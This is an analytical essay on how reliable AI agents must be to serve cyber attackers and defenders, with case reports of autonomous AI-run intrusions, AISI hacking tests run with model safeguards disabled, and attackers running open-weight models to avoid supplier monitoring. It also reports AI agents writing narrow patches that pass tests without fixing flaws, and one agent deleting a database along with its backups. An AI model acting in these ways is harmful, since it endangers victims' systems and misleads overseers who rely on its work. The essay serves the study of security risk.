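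Otto describes an attack that AI ran from end to end. Kelli Vanderlee, a Google analyst, made a somewhat narrower claim in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026). She said the attackers had automated finding the flaw, writing a program to exploit it, and using that program to get in. The server also held scripts for exploring a network and guessing passwords, but these don't show that agents carried out the later stages alone. People had built the system and connected it to AI models.

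Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had breached (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*). Without that number and the number of attempts, nobody can work out the system's success rate. The case shows that at least one operator considered an agent good enough to attack real targets unsupervised, but an agent can meet that standard without succeeding often.

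### Why failures cost this operator so little

The operator of exploit_agent seems to have preferred certain kinds of French website, but any site of those kinds would do, so if an attack failed, the system could move on to the next. A spy who needs to get into a particular ministry can't switch targets in this way.

Targeting flaws that had already been patched also helped, because a published update shows roughly where the problem was and leaves an agent far less to search than if it were looking for an unknown flaw. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that Google thinks attackers may find this the more efficient use of AI. The agent also finds out quickly whether a break-in worked, so invented results, which the spies of 2025 had to catch by hand, waste little effort.

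Many of the attack programs that AI writes fail. After developers fixed two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, on 21 October, hundreds of purported exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most didn't work and that AI had probably written them. Some may have come from researchers or people seeking attention, so they don't show how often attackers' agents fail. But they suggest that a mass attacker can tolerate many failures. Suppose one program in 20 works and each costs $10 to write and test. A working one then costs $200 on average, or 20 cents per site if the operator can use it on 1,000 websites. The model has to get the program right only once, because a finished program does the same thing every time.

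Attackers don't always pay these small costs. Google found criminals stealing access to paid AI services or running models on other companies' cloud accounts. Matthews reports that some victims faced more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day. An attacker using stolen computing power loses almost nothing when an attempt fails, so the break-even reliability is also close to zero.

Human review would also slow such an attack down, so it would reach fewer systems before their owners installed the update. In late August attackers began exploiting two flaws in print-management software made by the Australian company PaperCut. Four days after the flaws became public, a campaign that had probably used AI to write its exploits hit hundreds of organisations, according to GreyNoise, a firm that monitors internet traffic.

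Finally, exploit_agent's operator could apparently tolerate being noticed. Unsupervised agents leave a conspicuous trail, which Google says makes them easier to detect for now. Detection matters less to a thief who has already copied the data and doesn't plan to come back.

### More attacks, by familiar methods

The attacks that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described on 24 November have much in common with this one. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that organisations in several sectors had suffered incidents involving agentic offensive frameworks. These are software packages, often built for authorised security testing, that let AI agents run the steps of a network intrusion. The NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September.

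None of the weaknesses were new, and a typical attacker could already get the tools the frameworks used, but the attacks were faster, more persistent and cheaper. An agent can try every login and entry point it finds, learn from the error messages, and carry on all night. A person would give up on most of these attempts because the likely result wouldn't justify the time, but a cheap agent makes them worth trying even if nearly all of them fail.

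The US cybersecurity agency CISA issued guidance at about the same time as Switzerland, Italy and Germany issued alerts. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) reports that all four described familiar attacks that now move faster and reach further. The NCSC thinks standard precautions would prevent nearly everything it has seen.

This evidence is biased because agencies only learn about attacks that somebody noticed. The NCSC says the frameworks are noisy and therefore easy to detect. A careful attacker who used agents quietly would be less likely to appear in its reports. The rise in crude attacks is probably real, but it doesn't rule out more skilful use of agents.

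The FBI has warned that state-sponsored groups, not only petty criminals, use the best-known framework, and Martin notes that reports linked it to a breach of the European Commission in October. Some state operations can evidently tolerate attracting attention, so how much a failure matters depends more on the particular operation than on who is behind it.

### Stuxnet and NotPetya

Two older attacks show what can happen when an operator releases software that it can't call back. Neither used AI agents.

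Stuxnet, a computer worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine), damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium-enrichment plant. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has acknowledged it. The plant's control systems had no internet connection, so the attackers couldn't steer the worm once it was inside and had to decide its behaviour in advance. It had an expiry date and sabotaged equipment only where it found a particular arrangement of machines.

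These limits worked well at containing physical damage. By late September 2010 Stuxnet had infected about 100,000 computers, according to the security firm Symantec, yet it is not known to have done serious physical damage outside Iran. But the spread ended its secrecy. A Belarusian security company found the worm in June 2010 while helping a customer in Iran, and researchers around the world then analyzed it. This was a serious failure for the operators, even though the software had done what they wanted at Natanz.

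NotPetya did far more harm to bystanders. In June 2017 Russian military intelligence hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It spread by itself through company networks and disabled computers at firms including the Danish shipping company Maersk, the American drug maker Merck and even the Russian oil company Rosneft. A White House assessment put the damage at more than $10 billion.

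The people who launched the attack bore very little of that $10 billion. The United States later charged six Russian officers, who remained out of its reach. In the break-even rule, L counts only the operator's loss, so an attacker who doesn't care about strangers may treat an uncontrolled spread as a minor loss, or even a benefit. NotPetya is therefore weak evidence that the risk of spreading too far restrains attackers. That risk restrains those who fear retaliation, have allies on the same networks, or want to use the same method again.

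For these operators, and for spies, the required reliability can be very high. Suppose a criminal pays $168 for each attempt on a network and would gain $10,000 from access. Attempts are worthwhile if more than 1.7% of them succeed. But if access is worth $1 million to a spy service and a failed attempt exposes an operation worth $9 million, the agent must succeed 90% of the time to break even. The spy service also needs the agent to stay hidden, so an agent that gets in 95% of the time but stays hidden in only half of those cases has a success rate of 47.5%.

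### Where careful operators keep people involved

Little is public about how spies and saboteurs supervise their AI agents, and the clearest case is the 2025 campaign. Its operators let Claude scout, search and sort freely, but kept control of the steps that could alert the victim or that they couldn't reverse. They also seem to have handed access to other teams once inside. On Sheridan's scale of automation, the scouting was close to full automation, while the break-in stayed at level 5, which requires human approval.

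Some of the attacks the NCSC described may also divide the work between agents and people. Faisal (2026) notes in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that some caused outages, while others gave intruders a foothold for further activity by agents or people. An attacker can cheaply let agents try to break into thousands of organisations, then take over by hand at the few that matter. That attacker would accept low reliability during the search but insist on much higher reliability afterwards.

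People can also stay involved to make the agent better. *Apereo hacks show how hard an experienced hacker can go* (2026) covers research by the security company CrowdStrike on a hacker who used open-source AI tools to breach three organisations in five days. Human feedback improved the attacks each time. Under the break-even rule, a reviewer's role is to stop bad actions, but a skilled hacker can also raise the agent's success rate, which is a reason to stay involved even when failures have minor consequences.

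States are trying to automate more. Google's November report described a China-linked group that was building an automated attack framework, probably for espionage. Cybersecurity Dive reports that a China-linked group with a history of targeting governments had built one with AI assistance. People may still be involved, since the 2025 group's framework was also largely automated and still stopped for approval. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, told Information Age that well-resourced state groups keep an advantage in long, targeted operations, while AI mainly helps smaller criminal groups do work that once required a specialist.

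### The hardest test so far

On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported much greater reliability than the 2025 campaign suggested. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network with strong defences. AISI had planted a route for the models to find in earlier tests, but not in this one. It gave the models a goal, and they had to find their own way to it without human help.

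| Simulated network | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones: small, weakly defended | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower: industrial controls | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy: hardened company network | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
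| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The Claude figures come from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. An unrelated technical fault ended a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra early. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, and that Britain's AI minister said nobody had expected a model to solve it before 2027.

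GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that both successful models formed and tested hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. An agent whose errors piled up could hardly succeed every time in runs that long, so these models must have been good at recovering from mistakes.

The conditions favoured the models in several ways:

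- AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work.
- The network had automated protection, but no person or AI was watching for intruders and responding.
- A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended.
- One of the usual Windows security features was off because it didn't work well in the simulation.

The network was also smaller than most real ones, with no cloud services or real users. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to navigate. AISI considers the results "a floor, not a ceiling", partly because better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide might help the models do more.

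Twelve successes in twelve runs show, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78% on this network. They are much weaker evidence about other networks, because every run used the same one. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested the older of the two successful models on a variety of real software and hardware. The model solved 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones, 39% of hard ones and none in the top category, "elite". Its success rates on the first three categories were two to four and a half times those of GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who can choose among many targets could do very well with a 39% success rate, but one who needs to get into a particular system could easily find that the agent never succeeds.

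### Does only detection still hold back skilled attackers?

In Zero Energy's test, the models lost only time when an action failed, and they could learn from the error and try again. On a network with a good security team, any of those failures might have ended the attack. The test therefore can't settle whether the best agents are now reliable enough that skilled attackers need only worry about getting caught, though its results might suggest they are.

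The compounding formula shows how closely the two limits are connected. Suppose an agent makes 200 noticeable mistakes on its way to the goal, and each one independently has a 1% chance of leading defenders to shut it out. The agent then has a 13% chance of reaching the goal. That chance rises to 82% if a more reliable agent makes only 20 such mistakes, or if the agent still makes 200 but less attentive defenders respond to only one in 1,000 on average.

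Some defenders respond far better than others. CISA recently had its human security testers attack two American infrastructure organisations at the same time. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) recounts that staff at one of them noticed the first malicious program and disconnected the affected machines within 2 to 20 minutes. At the other, thousands of false alarms buried the real ones, and nobody responded. The testers eventually reached the most sensitive systems at both, although such exercises often continue after a detection so that the testers can examine the rest of the network. Against the organisation that never responded, an agent that set off many alarms might have done as well as one that set off few.

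Agents may become harder to detect. The NCSC warns that future frameworks could prioritise stealth, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once on 20 of Irregular's 22 short exercises, a set that included some on evading detection. Succeeding at least once on a short exercise is much easier than staying hidden throughout a months-long operation, so unreliability probably still limits what careful spies will delegate. It no longer seems to be much of a barrier for attackers who can target many organisations and don't mind getting caught at most of them.

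Skilled attackers also have to avoid detection by the company that supplies the model. Anthropic discovered the 2025 campaign through the attackers' use of Claude, then banned their accounts and notified victims. Attackers can avoid this by running an open-weight model on their own computers, but they lose some capability. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* cites an AISI estimate from earlier in 2026 that these models were four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber skills. If that gap holds, attackers will get a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra that no supplier monitors sometime between about March and June 2027. AISI cautions that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will match the larger advances that closed models have made since February.

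## Why do defenders need more reliable agents than attackers do?

In September 2026 Dave Chismon, chief technology officer for architecture at Britain's NCSC, argued in the agency's post *One does not simply defend agentically* that defenders can't use AI agents as freely as attackers can. He opened by citing the security researcher Halvar Flake, who says that attackers face only technical problems and defenders only political ones.

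Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, summarises Chismon's reasons. An attacker's agent can tell when it has succeeded, because the break-in works or the malware contacts its owner. Defensive work often gives no such signal. A failed attack usually has no further consequences, but defenders change live systems, where a bad patch can cut off remote access and a bad firewall rule can stop part of the business. Someone therefore has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it. Chismon remarked that some board members would see little difference between an attack that took down the company's IT and a botched defence that did the same.

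He advised organisations to start with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarise reports of new threats for human analysts. He said they should judge the risk of automating anything else by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. He accepted that nobody yet knows how to make autonomous defence safe enough to deploy, and said that organisations should meanwhile keep improving their security by traditional means.

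Only part of this argument is about reliability. *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers* (Heaton, 2026) repeats some of the NCSC's examples of what holds defenders back. For instance, they have to persuade whoever runs a system to find time for an update, or get money to replace an old server, and even a flawless agent would have to wait for that money.

Agents complete far more long tasks when they can catch and fix their own mistakes. Attackers' agents can often find their mistakes by trying an attack and seeing whether it works. Defenders' agents lack that signal of success. If one tries to close a security hole and no attack follows, the fix may have worked, or nobody may have tried to use the hole. The same model can therefore be less reliable in defence than in attack, although defenders need it to be more reliable.

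### Certain costs and uncertain benefits

The break-even rule supports Chismon's conclusion, which can hold even when an attack would cost far more than a mistake. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an attacker will use a flaw before staff install the update by hand, and that a break-in would cost $1 million. An agent that successfully installs the update at once saves the company $10,000 on average. If a botched update causes a $200,000 outage, the agent has to succeed more than 95% of the time to be worth using.

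Defenders need more reliable agents than attackers do because most defensive actions guard against attacks that would never have happened. An attacker gains the full value of each success, while the expected benefit of a defensive action is the harm an attack would do multiplied by the chance of that attack. But if the defender's agent causes an outage, the company suffers the full loss.

### Ten attacks in a million events

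Defenders also have to find the attacks, which are rare among ordinary activity. Suppose a company's security software examines a million events a day, such as logins and file downloads, and ten of them belong to attacks. If the software flags 99% of the attack events and only 0.1% of the harmless ones, it will raise about 10 real alarms and 1,000 false ones a day, so only about 1% of its alarms will be real.

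If an agent isolated the machine behind each alarm, it would disconnect about 1,000 healthy machines a day to stop ten attacks. At a company with 10,000 computers, that could be a tenth of them. An attacker who learned how the agent worked could also set off alarms on purpose to make it shut down the company's computers.

Whether isolation is worthwhile depends on the machine. With 101 false alarms for every real one, stopping a real attack must save more than 101 times what a false alarm costs. If wrongly isolating a laptop costs $100 in lost work, stopping an attack has to save more than $10,100, which is plausible. If wrongly isolating a payment server costs $50,000, stopping an attack has to save about $5 million.

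| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real | Minimum saving per real attack, laptop | Minimum saving per real attack, payment server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1% | $10,100 | $5.05 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 9% | $1,010 | $505,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 50% | $101 | $50,500 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 91% | $10 | $5,050 |

Catching more attacks barely helps. If the software caught every attack but raised the same 1,000 false alarms, 99% of its alarms would still be false.

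People can't easily check this many alarms either. At ten minutes each, 1,010 alarms would keep 21 analysts busy for a full working day. An AI agent could sort them first. If it dismissed 99% of the false alarms and 5% of the real ones, about 19 alarms would remain, roughly half of them real, and one analyst could check them in a little over three hours. But the agent would also dismiss a real attack about every two days, so even an agent that only advises can do harm if nobody checks what it dismisses.

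Software developers have a similar problem with AI tools that search for security flaws. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. Few of the discarded findings were ready to send to a busy developer, though they weren't necessarily all false, since several findings can describe the same flaw.

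### When the defence causes the outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent customers an update to help its Falcon software recognise new attacks. An error in the update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Parametrix, a company that models technology risks for insurers, estimated that America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion, about half the White House's estimate of the worldwide damage from the NotPetya cyberattack.

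No AI agent was involved. CrowdStrike had checked the faulty update with a program that also had a bug, then released the update to all customers at once. Withdrawing it after 78 minutes didn't fix many of the crashed computers, which couldn't stay on long enough to download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand.

In November 2026 a series of outages raised similar worries. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) lists failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, among others. A fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped flights nationwide for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. The government said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them. Microsoft said neither AI nor agents caused its outage.

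Officials tied one of the failures to security patching. AI had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, and organisations were hurrying to install the fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said this patching had caused some systems to "not come back up", including at the NSA. The NSA said the network had gone down during scheduled routine maintenance. Both accounts could be true, because staff often install updates during maintenance.

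One such case doesn't show that hurried patching caused the other outages. Whittaker (2026), in *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?*, blames decades of underinvestment in ageing systems and notes that large outages almost never result from attacks. But both causes can contribute to the same outage, since an update is more likely to break an old, neglected system. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*, reports that former security officials also think pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase the risk of downtime.

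How often updates cause outages depends on their number as well as their quality. If one update in 1,000 causes an outage, a company that installs 100 a month will have an outage about every ten months. If AI finds so many flaws that the company has to install 1,000 a month, it will have an outage about every month, even though each update is just as reliable.

### Do AI-written patches hold up?

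In the outages above, people wrote the changes. Agents can now write patches themselves. The largest public test of this was the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems worked for about six days without human help on real open-source software in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the flaws and patched 43. They took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch, and each task cost about $152.

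Those totals combine the best results of seven systems. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's own account, reports that its system submitted plausible patches for 42 flaws and that the organisers accepted 31 of them after checking by hand. For *SoK* (2026), an analysis of the competition, Zhang, Park and colleagues also gave planted flaws to Claude Code. It produced 53 patches that passed every automatic test, but experts found that 20 of them were wrong. One patch, for an image library, stopped the crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures.

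*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer agents on 213 flaws in real programs. Earlier evaluations had mostly checked whether a patch stopped one known attack. *PatchBench* also generated variations of each attack, and compared how the agent's patched program and a correctly patched version behaved on harmless inputs.

| Agent | Appeared to fix the flaw | Passed the stricter check |
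|---|---|---|
| Atlantis, the competition winner (2025) | 42 flaws | 31 flaws |
| Claude Code, on the competition's flaws | 53 patches | 33 patches |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, on PatchBench | 97% of flaws | 59% of flaws |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, on PatchBench | 98% of flaws | 57% of flaws |

An attacker's agent can keep trying until the attack works, but extra attempts help a defender much less if the available test accepts a bad patch. In about half of the GPT-5.6 Sol patches that stopped the known attack but failed the stricter checks, the agent had added a narrow safety check near where the program crashed, and other inputs could still reach the underlying flaw. Another agent stopped a crash in a network-monitoring program by deleting the whole feature that contained it. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per flaw increased GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate only from 59% to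 about 62%.

These results probably understate what agents can do now. Shen and colleagues deliberately chose flaws whose cause was not at the point of the crash, which makes them harder than average to fix. GPT-5.6 Sol is also older than GPT-6 Astra, which is much better at attacking networks and may be similarly better at patching.

Researchers also disagree about how to measure success. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested two leading models on six complex flaws for the password-manager company 1Password. Wheeler, in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, reports that only 26% of the patches fully fixed the flaw without materially changing how the program behaved. Reviewers at the security company Trail of Bits objected that some instructions told the agents to apply the wrong fix or forbade testing. By their count,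 86% of the patches blocked the supplied attack. Their criticism of the instructions is fair, but the 86% could greatly overstate success. In PatchBench, the best agents blocked 97% of supplied attacks but fully fixed fewer than 60% of the flaws.

Agents do even worse when they must find the problem as well as fix it. In *SecProbe* (2026), no agent passed more than 30% of its attempts under strict scoring, though many made partial progress.

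An incomplete patch may stop attackers who all copy the same published method, which gives defenders time to make a proper repair. But attackers also study published patches to find the flaws those patches fix, as Google's exploit_agent case showed, so a patch that closes only one route may lead them to the others. The defender may also wrongly assume that the patch finished the work.

Mierczuk and colleagues argue that, for a human reviewer, checking a complex patch often takes as much understanding as writing a correct one. In that case the agent saves the reviewer little time, and a company is tempted to skip the review. Stricter automatic checks may be a better solution. The team Shellphish ran each patched program on random inputs for five minutes before submitting the patch, and none of its scored patches was wrong. But it scored less than a third of the winner's points for patching,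 partly because its system had technical problems and probably also because it held back patches that it couldn't confirm.

### Testing on copies and changing a few machines at a time

Defenders have an important advantage over attackers because they own the systems. They can test a change on a copy, apply it to a few machines, watch what happens and reverse it if it goes wrong. These precautions limit the damage a mistake can do, so the agent does not need to be as reliable as it would without them.

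Suppose an agent manages updates for 10,000 computers. Each update prevents an average of $100,000 in losses from attacks, and a faulty one costs $500 for every computer it reaches. If the agent updates all the computers at once, a faulty update costs $5 million. If the agent starts with 100 computers and stops when they fail, the cost is $50,000, unless the fault doesn't show up until the update has reached all the others.

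| How the agent releases updates | Average cost of a faulty update | Break-even reliability |
|---|---|---|
| All computers at once | $5,000,000 | 98% |
| 100 first, 30% of faults stay hidden | $1,535,000 | 94% |
| 100 first, 5% of faults stay hidden | $297,500 | 75% |
| 100 first, no faults stay hidden | $50,000 | 33% |

Staged release is one of the strongest replies to Chismon, because it can make an agent worth using with a success rate of 75% or even 33%, far below the 98% it would otherwise need. But the benefit depends on how quickly faults appear. A small first stage would have caught CrowdStrike's error, because the computers crashed almost at once, and the company began releasing such updates in stages afterwards. It would probably not have caught the defect behind Microsoft's November outage. Microsoft had been deploying that network fix since the summer, and the defect caused no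 failures for months.

Stages also take time, and most of the computers remain unprotected in the meantime. The PaperCut campaign struck four days after the flaws became public. A one-day trial would have fit within those four days, but a monthly maintenance schedule would have been too slow.

An undo function helps only if the agent can't destroy it. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database also deleted the backups, so a defender should keep backups where the agent can't access them. Some actions can't be reversed, such as deleting evidence that investigators need.

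Much defensive work doesn't touch live systems. Developers can have agents search new code for flaws and propose repairs before anyone uses it. A bad repair then usually just fails a test or wastes some of a reviewer's time. Defenders can therefore accept much less reliable agents for work on unreleased software than for changes to software that customers already depend on.

### The cost of waiting for a person

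Keeping a person in charge of urgent decisions becomes a greater disadvantage as attacks get faster. According to The Record, the NCSC said in July 2026 that attackers using AI could already do some searches for targets and flaws in minutes that used to take weeks.

Suppose an alarm goes off on a laptop and an analyst will need an hour to check it. Isolating the laptop at once would prevent the damage an intruder would do in that hour. If that damage would be $5,000 and isolating a healthy laptop costs $100, acting at once is worthwhile when more than 2% of alarms are real. If only 1% are real, the company should wait for the analyst. But if a faster intruder would do $20,000 of damage in the same hour, the threshold falls to 0.5%, and the company should let an agent isolate the laptop without asking, even though the alarms are no more accurate.

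More frequent attacks have a similar effect. In the earlier example, an agent needed a 95% success rate to install an update that had a 1% chance of preventing a $1 million break-in. If that chance rises to 10%, the agent needs only 67%. Attackers who use unreliable agents on a large scale can therefore make it reasonable for defenders to use less reliable agents too.

The same reasoning led navies to let the Phalanx gun fire by itself, but almost anything the gun could fire at is a threat, while 99% of the alarms in the example are false. At that false-alarm rate, even an intruder who would do $1 million of damage in an hour wouldn't justify automatically isolating the payment server. Defenders of critical systems need better alarms or less disruptive responses, such as blocking one suspicious connection instead of disconnecting the whole server.

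Faster attacks also give defenders more reason to use agents, but they don't make the agents safer. A defender may be right to accept more wrongly isolated laptops and failed updates in order to respond faster, but those failures will still affect customers and staff.

### What defenders already automate

Many companies have long let software block dangerous email, quarantine known malware and lock accounts after repeated failed logins. These actions are narrow, and people can usually reverse them in minutes. The same companies rarely let software change critical systems without approval.

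| Defensive action | Usual practice | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Block a suspicious email or known malware | Automatic | Someone releases it later |
| Summarise threat reports or rank alarms | AI advises, a person decides | An analyst may miss an attack |
| Update office computers | Automatic, often in stages | Staff lose working time |
| Isolate a laptop or lock an account | Automatic at some companies, if the evidence is strong | One person can't work |
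| Change a main firewall or update a critical server | A person approves | Customers may lose a service |
| Change a program's code | A developer approves | The flaw may remain, or a new one may appear |

Some products already take stronger action. Microsoft's Defender can automatically disable accounts and isolate devices during an attack if several sources of evidence agree. For especially important machines, it can block particular kinds of connection and leave the rest working. The same reasoning applies in the laptop and server example, where the same alarm justified isolating one machine but not the other.

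Defenders are under growing pressure to let agents do more. In Darktrace's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a survey of more than 1,500 security professionals, 87% said they were seeing more AI-driven threats. Darktrace sells automated defences, so it benefits from that message. The figure also reflects how threatened defenders feel and doesn't measure how much they let agents do.

The British government is planning for much more autonomy. The NCSC's Cyber Shield project would use agents to find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure, and Computer Weekly reports that they may not need human intervention. CPO Magazine expects the project to start by detecting flaws and threats, which current agents can do, and describes automatic responses to break-ins as a much longer-term goal.

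Companies could speed up some defensive work without better agents. Heaton points out that a director can, in an afternoon, approve time for updates or the replacement of an obsolete system. A more reliable agent won't remove a delay caused by a slow approval process rather than by doubts about a particular change.

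## How should risk forecasts take reliability into account?

Forecasts of AI risk often give only the year when AI will be able to do something dangerous or important. In a February 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, a series of short research updates, Thomas Kwa used a simple model to predict that AI would automate 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. The 99% is the share of the work AI would do, not its success rate, so the predicted date does not indicate how often that work would go wrong.

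For many threats, the forecast date depends on how reliable an agent has to be. An attacker may profit from an agent that fails 99 times in 100, while a defender may need one that fails less than once in 100, so the same series of models will become useful to them in different years.

### One task, several dates

Time horizons allow a rough estimate of the difference. Suppose agents complete a certain task half the time today, and their horizons double every four months at every success rate. Under a constant hazard, the number of doublings before they complete it with success rate p is

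log₂(ln 0.5 / ln p).

For a success rate of 99%, the number of doublings is log₂ 69, or about 6, and these take 24 months. Under a Weibull curve with a k of 0.6, that number is divided by 0.6, which gives about 10 doublings, or 41 months.

The table shows the wait in months for other success rates, and adds the log-logistic curve, the type METR uses. A negative number means agents reached that rate before today.

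| Success rate needed | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Log-logistic, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −11 | −18 | −27 |
| 10% | −7 | −12 | −13 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 11 | 18 | 13 |
| 99% | 24 | 41 | 27 |
| 99.9% | 38 | 63 | 40 |

An attacker who needs a 1% success rate could have started using agents for this task between 11 and 27 months ago, while a defender who needs 99% must wait another 24 to 41 months. The attacker can therefore start three to five years before the defender, depending on which curve is used.

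The four-month doubling time is only an illustration, but it is close to recent estimates. METR's latest figure is about 3.6 months, and *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on an earlier update, uses 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. In 2025, when the doubling time was seven months, Ord calculated that agents would reach 99% success on a task about four years after they reached 50%, and that each further nine would take two more years. Faster progress has shortened the wait between 50% and 99%, but Ord's later switch to the Weibull curve lengthens it by almost as much. The wait is 43 months with seven-month doublings and a constant hazard, and 41 months with four-month doublings and the Weibull curve.

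The dates for high success rates could be even later if the 99% horizon grows more slowly than the 50% horizon, as METR's 80% horizon seems to have done. If the 99% horizon doubled every six months instead of every four, the wait would be 37 months under a constant hazard and 61 months under the Weibull model.

### From a threat to a date

A forecaster can estimate a date for a particular threat in five steps:

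1. Name the threat: who would use the agent, for what task, and what would count as success.
2. Work out the break-even reliability from what that operator gains from a success and loses from a failure.
3. Estimate how often an agent completes tasks of that kind and length, using results from real work where possible.
4. Allow for retries, which can raise the success rate, and for checks, which can lower the rate the operator needs.
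5. Convert any remaining gap into months, and add the time people will take to start using the agent.

Risk forecasts should name the threat precisely, because "AI cyberattacks" covers operators who require very different levels of reliability. The attacks reported since November 2025 are consistent with this. An unsupervised system broke into whichever websites had missed an update, while the spies whose methods became public had kept people in charge of the riskiest steps.

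Benchmark scores usually need adjusting before a forecaster can use them. In March 2026 METR found that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed the tests in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. An agent that passes the tests on 80% of tasks might produce acceptable changes on only about 40%. The right adjustment depends on the threat, because an attacker can use a working attack program even if it is badly written.

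Supervised use of agents can begin a year or more before unsupervised use, because checks lower the success rate that agents need. In the break-even example, reviewers who caught 90% of failures lowered the rate a defender needed from 99% to 91%. With four-month doublings, agents reach 91% between 13 and 22 months before they reach 99%.

### A threat that needs one success in 300

Suppose a criminal group wants to steal data from any company it can, and its agent gets into 1% of the companies it attacks. If it attacks 300 companies and the results are independent, its chance of at least one success is

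1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95%.

An attacker whose agent succeeds 1% of the time can expect about three successes in 300 attempts. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run in the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test cost $168. At that price, 300 attempts would cost about $50,000, or $16,800 per success. The campaign would be profitable if a typical victim's data were worth more than $16,800. Forecasters should therefore date this threat from when agents reach a success rate of about 1%, not 50%.

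The result depends on the 300 tries being at different targets. Suppose the agent can never get into 90% of companies, and gets into the others on 10% of tries. Its average success rate is still 1%, and one try at each of 300 companies still gives a 95% chance of at least one success. But 300 tries at a single company, chosen at random, give only about a 10% chance, because there is a 90% chance that the agent can never get into that company.

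Being detected once can also prevent further attempts. If each attempt carries a 2% chance that the AI supplier notices and closes the group's accounts, the group's chance of succeeding before that happens is only about a third. Open-weight models avoid this risk, so when open models become good enough may matter more than when the best closed models do.

The number of attempts matters as much as the success rate. If agents' success rate rises from 1% to 2%, the same number of attempts produces twice as many break-ins. If attempts become ten times cheaper and attackers make ten times as many, break-ins increase tenfold even if the agents don't improve. A forecast based only on capability would leave out that increase.

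### A threat that needs 99%

High thresholds apply to attackers who can't risk failing, and to companies that let agents run systems many people depend on. Suppose a payment company would let an agent update its main servers without approval once the agent succeeds 99% of the time, and agents now complete half of such updates. Agents would reach that threshold in 24 months under a constant hazard and in 41 months under the Weibull. Managers would then need time to approve the change before the payment system started to depend on unsupervised agents.

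Retries could eliminate the wait. If the agent works on a copy of the system, and a program can check with certainty whether the update worked, seven independent tries raise a 50% success rate to 99.2%. But if the agent fails every time on a third of updates, as GPT-5 did on a third of METR's two-hour tasks, no number of retries can raise its success rate above 67%. The forecast for one agent and one job can therefore range from today to more than three years away, depending on why the agent fails.

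The company may also hand over too early. Many individual users already let agents act without asking, because approving each action is tiresome or because that is the default setting. A forecaster who assumes that every operator waits until agents reach break-even reliability will predict too little automation and too few accidents.

### Do risk reports take account of reliability?

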